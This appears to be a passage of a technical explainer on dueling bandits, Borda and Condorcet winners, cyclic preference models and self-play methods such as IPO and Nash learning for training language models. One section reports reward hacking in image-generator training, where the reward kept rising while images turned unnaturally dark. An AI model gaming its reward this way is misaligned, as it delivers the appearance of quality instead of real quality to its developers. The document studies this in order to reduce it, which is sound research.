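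3. If the first option, i, beats the second, j, it adds 1 / (K · q(i) · q(j)) to i's running total, where q(i) and q(j) are the probabilities of drawing them. Otherwise it adds nothing.
4. It makes each option's new probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η sets the speed of learning. It then mixes in a small chance γ of picking an option at random.

The division in the third step gives rarely drawn options more credit for each win, so drawing some options more often than others doesn't skew the totals on average. In the three-response example, with equal probabilities, each win by the first option adds 3 to its total. A's total then grows by an average of 0.60 per round, which is its Borda score when a comparison with itself counts as one half.

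The random picks keep every option's estimate up to date, but they also cause the method's high regret. With 8 options and a million rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.026, so about one pick in forty is random through the last round.

Dueling-EXP3 achieves the (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) rate even if the preferences change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on the learner's choices. Such changes thus do not worsen the worst-case rate. But the benchmark is weak, because regret compares the learner only with the single option that has the highest total Borda score over all the rounds. If users prefer A for the first half and C for the second, a learner that always picks whichever of the two has the higher total score has no regret.

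Wu and colleagues adapt the method to options with features. Their version, BEXP3, assumes that μ is linear. Its regret is about (d log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

### How the algorithms compare in simulations

Wu and colleagues tested five methods over a million rounds, with 50 runs of each. The methods were BETC-GLM, BEXP3, Dueling-EXP3, an explore-then-commit method that ignores features, and UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that here always draws its second option at random.

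The first test used their hard case with six features, which gives 128 options. The best option beats every bad one with certainty and leads the runner-up by about 0.04. BETC-GLM and BEXP3 finished with the lowest regret. The two methods designed for dueling bandits without features did worse because they had to learn about each option separately. UCB's regret grew linearly, as expected. Its random second option alone adds 0.25 to the regret per round here, or 250,000 over the whole run.

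The second test used EventTime, a dataset in which crowd workers compared 100 historical events. The workers' preferences fit no consistent order, so this is a more realistic test of a method that allows cycles. BETC-GLM again had lower regret than the baselines, by a wider margin than in the first test. BEXP3 did equally well, even though the preferences followed a logistic curve instead of a straight line.

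But the features in this second test were artificial. Wu and colleagues generated random lists of five values, each +1 or −1, gave the same list to pairs with the same observed preference, and made sure that a model fitted to these features closely reproduced the workers' choices. The test therefore shows that BETC-GLM can exploit informative features. A developer who used text embeddings of AI responses would not know beforehand whether the embeddings were informative enough.

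### Results from 2024 to 2026

Recent work has mostly extended the T^(2/3) rate to more settings. For changing preferences, Suk and Agarwal use a stricter benchmark, the current Borda winner in each round. If the winner changes significantly L times, their algorithm incurs regret of about L^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), without needing L as an input.

The extra factor of L^(1/3) comes from having to relearn the winner. Suppose the T rounds are split into L equal periods, each with its own winner. Learning each winner from scratch incurs regret of K^(1/3) · (T/L)^(2/3), so the total over all L periods is L^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Splitting the same T rounds into eight periods therefore only doubles the regret.

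Other researchers have looked for a single algorithm that does well whether or not preferences change. A learner should be able to take advantage of fixed preferences and a clear winner, but it may not know whether these conditions hold. *Best-of-Three-Worlds Analysis for Dueling Bandits with Borda Winner* (Hu, Zhang and Kong, 2026) presents an algorithm that gives higher probability to options with high estimated scores, with a penalty term that stops it from concentrating on one option too early. The third "world" is an intermediate case in which preferences are fixed but an adversary alters them by a total amount C. The alterations add a term to the regret that grows like C^(2/3).

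*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* considers learners that show several options at once and see only which one wins. Its Borda algorithm, SA-MiDEX, initially assumes that preferences are fixed. It compares every pair many times to establish a baseline, then eliminates options whose Borda scores are clearly too low while continuing to check some random pairs. If the results for any pair drift too far from the baseline, it switches permanently to exponential weights.

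The table gives the regret bounds without their constants. Δ is the winner's smallest lead over any other option. The last row is for the separate Condorcet algorithm in the same paper. Its regret is based on how often an option loses to the Condorcet winner, so it is not on the same scale as Borda regret.

| Algorithm | Fixed preferences | Arbitrarily changing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, two separate algorithms | K · log(KT) / Δ² | (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
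| Hu and colleagues | K · log²T / Δ² | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), times logarithms |
| *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, Borda | K² · log(KT) / Δ² + K · log²T | K · √(T log(KT)) + (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
| *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, Condorcet | K · log T / Δ | √(KT) |

The bounds for fixed preferences grow very slowly with T, but they can be large at realistic scales. At a million rounds, log²T is about 191. With 8 options and ignoring constants, Hu and colleagues' bound for fixed preferences is below 20,000 only if the winner leads by more than 0.28. Few pools of good responses are likely to have a lead that large.

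SA-MiDEX also has a long first phase. With 8 options and a million rounds, the baseline takes about 13,700 rounds. With 100 options it would take 2.6 million, so the learner would run out of rounds before finishing. The paper acknowledges that this phase dominates when there are many options or few rounds, and suggests that structure such as features could shorten it.

Showing more options at once does not improve the worst-case rate either. Gajane (2024) proves in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* that regret still grows at least like K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when the learner sees only the winner of each group. The proof assumes that an option's chance of winning depends on its average chance of beating the others in the group. Gajane's algorithm comes close to this limit using only two different options per round and filling the remaining places with copies of them. The lower bound does not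 cover learners that see a full ranking of the group, which would contain more information.

### The easier problem of finding a Condorcet winner

The Condorcet rates in the table are lower because a Condorcet winner has to beat each rival directly, so comparing the two leading candidates is informative and incurs little regret. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) introduced the algorithm behind these rates by reducing the problem to ordinary bandits. The 2026 paper's use of this algorithm requires that one option beat or tie with every other in every round, even while the other preferences change.

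In June 2026, Wang and Ding's *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* showed that a learner can find a Condorcet winner with a number of comparisons proportional to K, when no pair is closer than some fixed gap. The method runs knockout tournaments in groups of increasing size and compares each group's winner with the current champion. Only the comparisons that involve the Condorcet winner must be correct, so cycles among the other options don't prevent the learner from finding it.

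Once the learner has a likely winner, it can compare that option with itself, and the total regret then grows like K · log T for a fixed gap. Wang and Ding count one unit of regret for every round in which either option is not the Condorcet winner. If a round instead adds no regret whenever at least one of the two options is the winner, the expected total stays finite however long the learner continues.

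Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that a Condorcet winner exists, and show how comparisons between other options can help identify it. Suppose W is the Condorcet winner but beats Y only 51% of the time, while Z beats Y 90% of the time. Confirming that W beats Y takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, but a handful of comparisons between Y and Z can show that Y loses to Z and so cannot be the Condorcet winner. The learner first has to find Z, and Saad and colleagues prove that their algorithm strikes a nearly optimal balance between the number of comparisons used for this search and the number used to confirm the result.

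This shortcut has no equivalent for Borda scores, because a response can lose heavily to another and still be the Borda winner. In the three-response example, the faster Condorcet methods would have no correct answer to find, because there is no Condorcet winner. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new pool of responses has one, so choosing these methods for their speed means risking a search for a winner that doesn't exist.

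## How can Borda scores be used to train an assistant?

A developer can train an assistant on Borda scores without a dueling-bandit algorithm. They can compute the scores from a preference model that allows cycles, train the assistant to beat a fixed competitor, or have a judge compare the assistant's own responses with each other. Borda scores can also help the developer decide which comparisons are worth paying for. Some of these methods have improved benchmark results, but mostly by small amounts, and there is little evidence that the gains come from handling cycles better.

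### Preference models that can represent cycles

The most direct method is to predict p(a,b) for every pair of responses and average each response's predictions over its opponents. A network that reads both responses together can do this and can represent a cycle. But it has to run once for every pair, or 120 times for 16 responses, and its prediction may change if the two responses swap places.

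The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It reads each response once and gives it a list of coordinates instead of a single score. With two coordinates, x and y, the predicted log-odds that a beats b are

s(a,b) = x(a) · y(b) − y(a) · x(b)

and the predicted probability is σ(s(a,b)). Swapping a and b only reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always sum to one. If every response has the same y, the formula reduces to a difference in x multiplied by a constant, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If y varies, the responses are like arrows pointing from the centre of a circle, and a beats b when b lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from a. Three evenly spaced arrows therefore form a cycle.

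Two coordinates are enough for the three-response example. With A at (1, 0), B at (0, 2.20) and C at (−0.18, −0.41), the model predicts a preference probability of 0.9 for A over B and 0.6 for both B over C and C over A. Larger sets of responses may need more coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues tested models with two to eight.

Averaging these probabilities gives the Borda scores. Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that averages the log-odds instead, which gives more weight to lopsided wins. Suppose one response beats two opponents 99% and 40% of the time, and another beats each of them 75% of the time. The second response has the higher Borda score, 0.75 against 0.695, but the first has the higher average log-odds, 2.09 against 1.10.

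Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50% to 63% right. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry models could not have scored above 67%.

The results were less clear for assistants trained with these models. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark where an AI judge compares an assistant's responses with GPT-4-turbo's. After three rounds of training, assistants trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons on this benchmark. But they also wrote longer responses, and once the benchmark corrected for length, they did worse than the Bradley-Terry assistants in all four.

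### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model, with two coordinates, can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. The model places the cycle's members all the way around a circle, but a response can only beat those in the half-turn ahead of it. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number, some cycle causes the same problem.

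Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score r to the cyclic part c:

s(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a,b)

An excellent response can then get a high enough r to beat all the others, whatever cycles they form. In the three-response example, r is 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B, and the cyclic part adds 1.00 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The log-odds of A over C are therefore 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, so the model correctly predicts that C wins 60% of the time.

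In the ideal version of this split, the cyclic part averages to zero over uniformly drawn opponents, so a developer who fits the hybrid model and averages its log-odds gets the same order as r alone gives. Averaging probabilities can give a different order because the logistic function is curved. In the example, though, both methods rank A first, C second and B last, as a Bradley-Terry model does. The cyclic part matters more if the developer wants to predict individual pairs or change the opponents later.

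Huang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench 2. The table shows average accuracy, using the better of two sizes for the General Preference Model and the hybrid.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B-it | Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

On Gemma-2B-it, the hybrid beats the General Preference Model by 1.23 points and Bradley-Terry by 1.70. We can learn little about cycles from these gains, because most RewardBench 2 prompts have one good response and three worse ones. The correct answers therefore contain no cycles, and a single score per response could in principle get every prompt right.

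The 1.23-point gain is also only slightly larger than the effect of a single design choice. On Gemma-2B-it, removing the feature that adjusts the strength of the hybrid's cyclic part to the prompt lowered the score by 1.14 points. On Llama, two of the three simplified versions of the larger hybrid scored higher than the complete one, by 0.37 and 0.58 points. Still, the benchmark suggests that a developer can add a cyclic part without making the model worse at finding good responses.

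Huang and colleagues also used these models to train assistants. With preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, the assistant trained with the hybrid scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, and the one trained with Bradley-Terry scored 40.9%. That is a much larger gap, but they also used a different training algorithm for the hybrid, so the preference model may account for only part of it.

### Winning against a fixed competitor

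A developer can also skip the preference model and train the assistant to win comparisons. Azar and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name identity preference optimisation (IPO). As Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, the assistant π should maximise

E[p(y,y′)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a response from the assistant and y′ is a response from a fixed competitor μ. The average of p(y,y′) over the competitor's responses is the Borda score of y, with μ as the opponent distribution. This is therefore the usual RLHF objective with a Borda score in place of the reward model's score, so in the ideal solution e^(Borda/β) replaces e^(r/β).

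The choice of competitor can change which response the assistant favours. The table shows the ideal solution for the three-response example when all three responses start equally likely and β is 0.1. A comparison between two copies of the same response counts as one half.

| What the competitor writes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response a third of the time | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| Always A | 26.8% | 0.5% | 72.7% |
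| Always B | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Always C | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |

IPO can reach this solution from ordinary preference data, with one vote per pair and no estimate of p(a,b). Let h(y) be the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), which measures how much training has raised the probability of y. For each recorded vote, the loss is

(h(winner) − h(loser) − 1/(2β))²

A vote for a over b pulls h(a) − h(b) towards 1/(2β), and a vote for b over a pulls it towards −1/(2β). Over many votes, the average target is (p(a,b) − 0.5)/β. When preferences form a cycle, no values of h can meet every target, but the least-squares fit still makes h(a) equal to (Borda(a) − 0.5)/β, plus a constant. In the example, with uniformly drawn pairs, A's targets are 0.4/β against B, −0.1/β against C and 0 against itself. Their average is 0.1/β, which equals (Borda(A) − 0.5)/β because A's Borda score is 0.60.

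This argument assumes much the same ideal conditions as the argument for Bradley-Terry models. IPO doesn't require a reward model, but it still has to generalise from sparse data.

IPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) differ most when all the recorded votes favour one response. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which in that case keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, whatever the value of β. With IPO, the gap stops growing at 1/(2β). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

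A fixed opponent becomes less useful as the assistant improves. If two responses beat an old model 97% and 99% of the time, their Borda scores are almost equal, even if judges would clearly prefer one to the other. Newer opponents would make the difference easier to see.

### Win rates within a group

The assistant itself can supply those opponents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use this procedure to train image generators:

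1. The model produces a group of G outputs for one prompt.
2. A judge model compares every pair in the group.
3. Each output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

The last step comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. Comparing every pair in a group of G outputs takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt, or 28 for a group of eight, while scoring each output separately takes eight judgments. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), a 2024 method for language models that slightly predates Pref-GRPO, also computed win rates among several responses to each prompt.

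Wang and colleagues wanted to stop reward hacking, where the reward keeps rising while quality falls. When they trained with separate scores from one reward model, the images became unnaturally dark. They attribute this to the last step, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If a reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into strong training signals. Replacing the scores with win rates reduced reward hacking and raised the result on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, by 5.84 points.

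Win rates don't remove this problem completely. If the judge ranks four outputs without ties or cycles, their win rates are always 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. After the last step, the best output gets a signal of 1.34 and the worst gets −1.34, no matter how much the outputs differ. A judge that declares ties between similar outputs would reduce this effect.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues compare several rewards for training language models. They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts with Qwen3-32B as the judge, then tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They ran each method five times, and the margins are standard deviations across runs.

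| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-14B before this training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Separate score from 1 to 10 | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
| Bradley-Terry fit to the group's comparisons | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| Win rate (PREF) | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Wins minus losses after removing cycles (TCR) | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

PREF beat separate scores by 3.2 points, about five times the standard error of that difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On MT-Bench, however, the model trained on separate scores did better, with 7.93 against PREF's 7.58 on the first turn and 7.39 against 7.10 on the second.

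The methods in the middle of the table are similar. HodgeRank fits scores whose differences best match the comparison results. When the judge compares every pair once, each response's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. Without ties, this gives the same training signal as PREF after the last step of GRPO, yet the two results differ by 0.9 points. The Bradley-Terry fit also ranks the group by number of wins, and the Elo ratings approximate that fit. These four rewards therefore give essentially the same order with different spacing, and the differences between their results are mostly due to chance.

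The evidence that removing cycles helps is suggestive but not conclusive. TCR leads PREF by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Without ties, the two rewards differ only in groups that contain a cycle. With the instructions used here, the judge produced cycles for 6.7% of RewardBench 2 prompts. If cycles were about as common in training, TCR changed the reward for roughly one group in fifteen, and it would be surprising if so few groups accounted for the whole lead. However, Liu and colleagues report a second set of results for the same model, judge and instructions, and TCR again leads PREF, by 51.8 to 50.6.

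### What the group win rate measures

PREF's judge gives one verdict per pair, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. If the judge's verdicts varied from one comparison to the next at the rates p(a,b), each response's average win rate would be its Borda score against the responses the assistant writes. If the judge always favoured the majority's choice, the win rates would instead be Copeland scores, as they are with majority labels. The responses in the three-response example would then tie, and the assistant would learn nothing from that group.

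A developer could recover the margins by asking the judge several times or by using its probability for each verdict, if those probabilities match how often people would agree. An AI judge that is almost always certain would give nearly the same result as before.

Liu and colleagues describe pairwise judging as a core component in the training of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and of Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Pairwise verdicts can feed into a reward in several ways, so this doesn't show that either company used win rates within a group.

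### A target that moves during training

With group win rates, the opponents change whenever the assistant does. In the three-response example, suppose the assistant starts by writing each response a third of the time. A has the highest score, so training makes A more common and B rarer. Suppose the mix becomes 66.5% A, 9.0% B and 24.5% C, as in the first row of the earlier table. Against opponents from that mix, A scores 0.51, B 0.26 and C 0.56, so C is now the Borda winner.

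A led because it beat B by a large margin, but that margin counts for less now that the assistant rarely writes B. Once B's share falls below one sixth, C overtakes A. Training that follows the current Borda winner will then start to favour C, and if C becomes common enough, B will overtake it.

Calandriello and colleagues prove a related result for a version of IPO that draws both responses from the current assistant. Training can stop only when the assistant satisfies

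π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(Borda_π(y)/β)

where Borda_π is the Borda score against the assistant's own responses and ∝ means "proportional to". The assistant appears on both sides, so this describes an equilibrium of the assistant playing against itself instead of a fixed winner. A developer who wants a stable Borda target has to keep the opponents fixed, or at least mix in responses from an older model.

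Progress is also harder to measure when the opponents change during training. Without ties, the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the responses are, so the developer can't tell from the average reward whether the assistant is improving. To find out, the developer has to compare it with something outside the group, such as the starting model.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy

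When expert judges are expensive, a developer may want to choose the most informative comparisons. Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, do this with a contextual Borda function, which gives the probability that a response to a particular prompt beats a uniformly random response to the same prompt. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with some random comparisons and uses them to estimate the Borda function, with an upper and lower limit for every prompt and response.
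2. For each prompt, it finds the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit of any response. It picks the prompt where these two numbers are furthest apart, because that is where the value of the best response is least certain.
3. For that prompt, it takes the response with the highest upper limit and has a judge compare it with a random response.
4. It updates the estimates and repeats the process. At the end, it answers each prompt with the response that had the highest lower limit at any stage.

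After T comparisons, the shortfall on the worst prompt is at most on the order of 1/√T, apart from factors that depend on how complicated the reward function can be. This rate is faster than the one for Borda regret because the algorithm isn't penalized for showing judges weak responses while it collects data. In simulations with 500 comparisons, the algorithm had lower regret than two methods that chose prompts at random.

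Mehta and colleagues assume that a single underlying reward generates all the preferences, which rules out cycles. The response with the highest Borda score then also has the highest reward, so they use the Borda function as a convenient way to find it. The estimates of the Borda scores don't depend on the assumption of a single reward.

Almost any real response from a language model would beat a uniformly random string of words, so *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) draws the opponents from the starting model instead. For each prompt in a large batch, the method generates responses from both the starting model and the current one. It estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the network's predictions vary. It then sends only the most uncertain prompts to the judge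 and trains on the verdicts with DPO. This needs fewer judgments but more computation, since the method generates responses to many prompts that no judge will see.

In eight experiments with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, on tasks that included helpful dialogue and haiku writing, the method improved performance by up to about 13% over choosing prompts and responses at random. The paper describes the results as somewhat noisy because few repetitions were feasible. GPT-4o-mini stood in for the human judges during training. The experiments don't show that the Borda function was responsible for the improvement, since another way of finding uncertain prompts might have worked as well.

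Choosing comparisons this way can also stop training from ranking responses by their Borda scores. The original algorithm estimates Borda scores correctly because it picks every opponent at random. The language-model version trains with DPO on pairs of one promising response from the current model and one random response from the starting model. If preferences cycle, minimizing DPO's Bradley-Terry loss on such uneven pairs need not produce the Borda ranking.

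Other methods for choosing comparisons don't use Borda scores. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave the assistant worse than the best policy by a constant amount. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses Thompson sampling, in which the learner repeatedly draws one plausible reward function and acts as if it were true. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and the assistant as human choices arrive, and selects comparisons using a network that estimates its own uncertainty about the reward. It reports a large reduction in the human data needed, which a developer can pursue without making the Borda winner the target.

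## Is a randomised equilibrium a better target than the Borda winner?

A developer who doesn't want to choose an opponent distribution can aim for a maximal lottery, which is a mix of responses that no other response or mix beats more than half the time. It does better than the Borda winner against the strongest opponent and worse against an average one. In theory it is also easier to learn from comparisons, but training a language model towards it is harder, and benchmark results don't yet show that it produces better assistants.

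### A mix that no response beats

Imagine two players who each choose a probability distribution over the responses to one prompt. Each draws a response, and a random judge picks the better of the two. The first player's payoff is the expected majority margin, where the margin of a over b is

M(a,b) = p(a,b) − p(b,a)

One player's gain is the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game. In the three-response example, M(A,B) is 0.8, and M(B,C) and M(C,A) are both 0.2. An opponent can therefore beat any single response, playing C against A, B against C, and A against B.

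However, a safe mix always exists, as Dudík and colleagues show using John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In any zero-sum game with finitely many options, there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v, and the second can keep the first player's average from exceeding v. Here both players have the same options and face the same margins, so they can guarantee the same average payoff. Since their payoffs sum to zero, v must be zero. A mix that guarantees an average margin of zero wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any opponent.

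To find this mix, one looks for probabilities w(a) that sum to one and satisfy

Σ w(a) · M(a,b) ≥ 0 for every response b

where the sum runs over the responses a. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The example has only three conditions:

- Against A: 0.2 · w(C) ≥ 0.8 · w(B)
- Against B: 0.8 · w(A) ≥ 0.2 · w(C)
- Against C: 0.2 · w(B) ≥ 0.2 · w(A)

Together they require w(C) ≥ 4w(B) ≥ 4w(A) ≥ w(C), so the quantities are equal. The maximal lottery therefore assigns probability 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C.

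A's 90% win rate over B raises its Borda score but lowers its share of the lottery. If A beat B only 60% of the time, each response would get a third. At 90%, an opponent who writes A gains much more whenever the lottery produces B. To avoid losing on average, the lottery must therefore include more C, the only response that beats A.

### What each target protects against

The table compares the lottery with an assistant that always writes the Borda winner. As before, a comparison between two identical responses counts as half a win.

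| | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| **Maximal lottery** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always writing A gives a Borda score of 0.65, while the lottery averages 0.50. But 60% of judges prefer C to A, so a competitor who noticed that the assistant always wrote A could exploit this by always writing C. No competitor can exploit the lottery this way. The lottery beats A exactly half the time, so neither target wins a direct contest.

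The Borda winner is the best reply to a known mix of alternatives, and the lottery is the safest choice when someone may pick the alternative after seeing what the assistant writes. Few users pick alternatives that way. They compare an answer with another product's or with what they expected, so an average over likely alternatives describes their situation better than the worst case does. The worst case matters more to a developer whose rivals tune their models to win head-to-head comparisons. The lottery also has a stronger worst-case guarantee than the Borda winner for people's average benefit, under assumptions that Halpern and colleagues set out.

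The lottery's other attraction is that it supplies its own opponent distribution. Against opponents drawn from it, A, B and C all have a Borda score of exactly 0.50, so training favours none of them. This is why C overtakes A in self-play when B's share falls below one sixth, B's share in the lottery.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. It therefore always picks X in the earlier example, where X narrowly beats both Y and Z but Y has the higher Borda score. In their paper on how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues prove that the lottery and the Borda winner coincide if judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

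### From voting theory to language models

Kreweras published the idea in 1965, and Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984. Others have repeatedly rediscovered it, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists several examples.

The randomised equilibrium appeals to voting theorists because it combines features of Borda's and Condorcet's approaches. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, start from two requirements. First, if two groups of voters would each accept the same outcome, the combined group should accept it too. Second, adding variants of one option should not change the probability of any other. The first requirement is characteristic of Borda's rule, and Condorcet-style rules that pick a single winner violate it. Brandl and colleagues prove that no non-random rule meets both requirements, and that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule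 that does, given some mild technical conditions.

Dudík and colleagues brought the idea to dueling bandits in 2015 under the name von Neumann winner. Their learner sees a context, such as a search query, before choosing, so they treat each policy as an option. The winner is a random mix of policies that beats or ties every policy on average over contexts, though it may lose in some of them.

Their first algorithm, called sparring, runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. In each round, each copy picks an option, and the copy whose option wins the comparison receives 1 while the other receives −1. Suppose each copy's regret is at most R, meaning that no fixed option would have earned it more than R extra. Adding the two regrets cancels the copies' own payoffs and leaves the total margin by which a fixed option would have beaten all the options they chose, so this margin is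 at most 2R. For bandit algorithms that can handle an adapting opponent, R is about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This grows more slowly with T than the K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) of Borda regret.

The case that is hard for Borda learning is easy when the target is a randomised equilibrium. All the good responses tie with each other, so each is already unbeaten, and the learner doesn't have to find the one that does slightly better against bad responses. But the two kinds of regret measure different losses, so the faster rate doesn't help a developer who wants the Borda winner.

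In 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to language models and called it Nash learning from human feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the procedure. The developer first fits a model of the comparison probabilities, then searches for the policy π with the best win rate against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π of the min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

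Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery, provided that judges who are indifferent choose at random.

### The penalty brings back the Borda order

In practice, each player's objective also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the resulting equilibrium for the three-response example when the starting model writes each response a third of the time.

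| Penalty β | A | B | C | Win rate against the strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 29.9% | 33.7% | 41.4% |
| 0.1 | 38.7% | 12.9% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 14.6% | 66.2% | 49.5% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

With β = 1, the order is A, C, B, the same as the Borda ranking. A strong penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model, so its responses are compared with roughly the starting mix, and their win rates are roughly the Borda scores against that mix. The two targets differ only when the penalty is weak.

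Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO, which draws both responses from the current assistant, makes the same average update as self-play in the penalised game. Online DPO does not, and when only two responses are possible, it has the same equilibrium as self-play only if judges are evenly split between them.

### Why self-play tends to circle

In the simplest form of self-play, the assistant competes with itself and training raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time. Without a penalty, the mix of responses tends to circle the equilibrium without settling, and only its average over all rounds converges. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the developer of a language model would therefore have to store many past versions and combine them to answer prompts.

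Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing opponents from a blend of the current and starting models. The latest version then converges to the penalised equilibrium, not the unpenalised one. Wang and colleagues solve a series of penalised games, using each solution as the reference model for the next. They prove that each solution is closer to the unpenalised equilibrium than the last. Within each game, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, while in ordinary self-play the error of the average shrinks only like 1/√k after k steps. Since it is hard to tell when a game has been solved, their practical version replaces the reference after a fixed number of steps.

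In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that, even without a penalty, the current mix approaches the equilibrium at a similarly fast rate after an initial period. Their "optimistic" update uses the latest result as a forecast of the next one. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The three-response example has one, but if we added a fourth response that nobody likes, no equilibrium would meet this condition. A large pool of responses will probably not meet it either, since Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which maximal lotteries contained fewer than four on average.

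These guarantees also hold for exact probabilities or idealised updates, whereas each update to a neural network changes many responses at once. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still describes finding an equilibrium as more delicate than ordinary training and requiring conservative updates.

### Results against Bradley-Terry training

A toy experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows the difference most clearly. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated choices among red, green and blue. With the five voters described earlier, three of whom rank blue first, the model trained on a Bradley-Terry reward almost always answered red, and the one trained by self-play almost always answered blue. When the preferences formed Condorcet's cycle, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the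 reward-trained model settled on green, although the cycle gave no reason to favour it.

They also removed green from the first test, and the reward-trained model switched from red to blue. The self-play model kept answering blue because blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, though they present this as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the three-response example, the lottery always picks A if only A and B are available. Adding C makes A and B equally likely, although 90% of judges still prefer A to B. Whether one mix beats another stays the same, since that depends only on the responses in those two mixes.

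Calandriello and colleagues tested these methods on real text, using a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles and another language model to judge the summaries. Online IPO's summaries beat those of a conventional reward-trained model 79% of the time, and online DPO's beat them 73% of the time. These win rates are probably inflated, because the researchers tuned the newer methods by comparing them with that baseline. Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, also reached 73%. A variant of IPO that has the same equilibrium as Nash-MD when their settings are equal beat Nash-MD 61% of the time, so how efficiently a method trains can matter as much as its target.

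Experiments by Wang and colleagues support updating the opponent. Their assistant was trained with three rounds of self-play on safety prompts, and GPT-4o preferred it to its starting model 79.5% of the time. An assistant trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1% of the time, with many ties. But safety is close to a single criterion, so there is little reason to expect cycles in these preferences.

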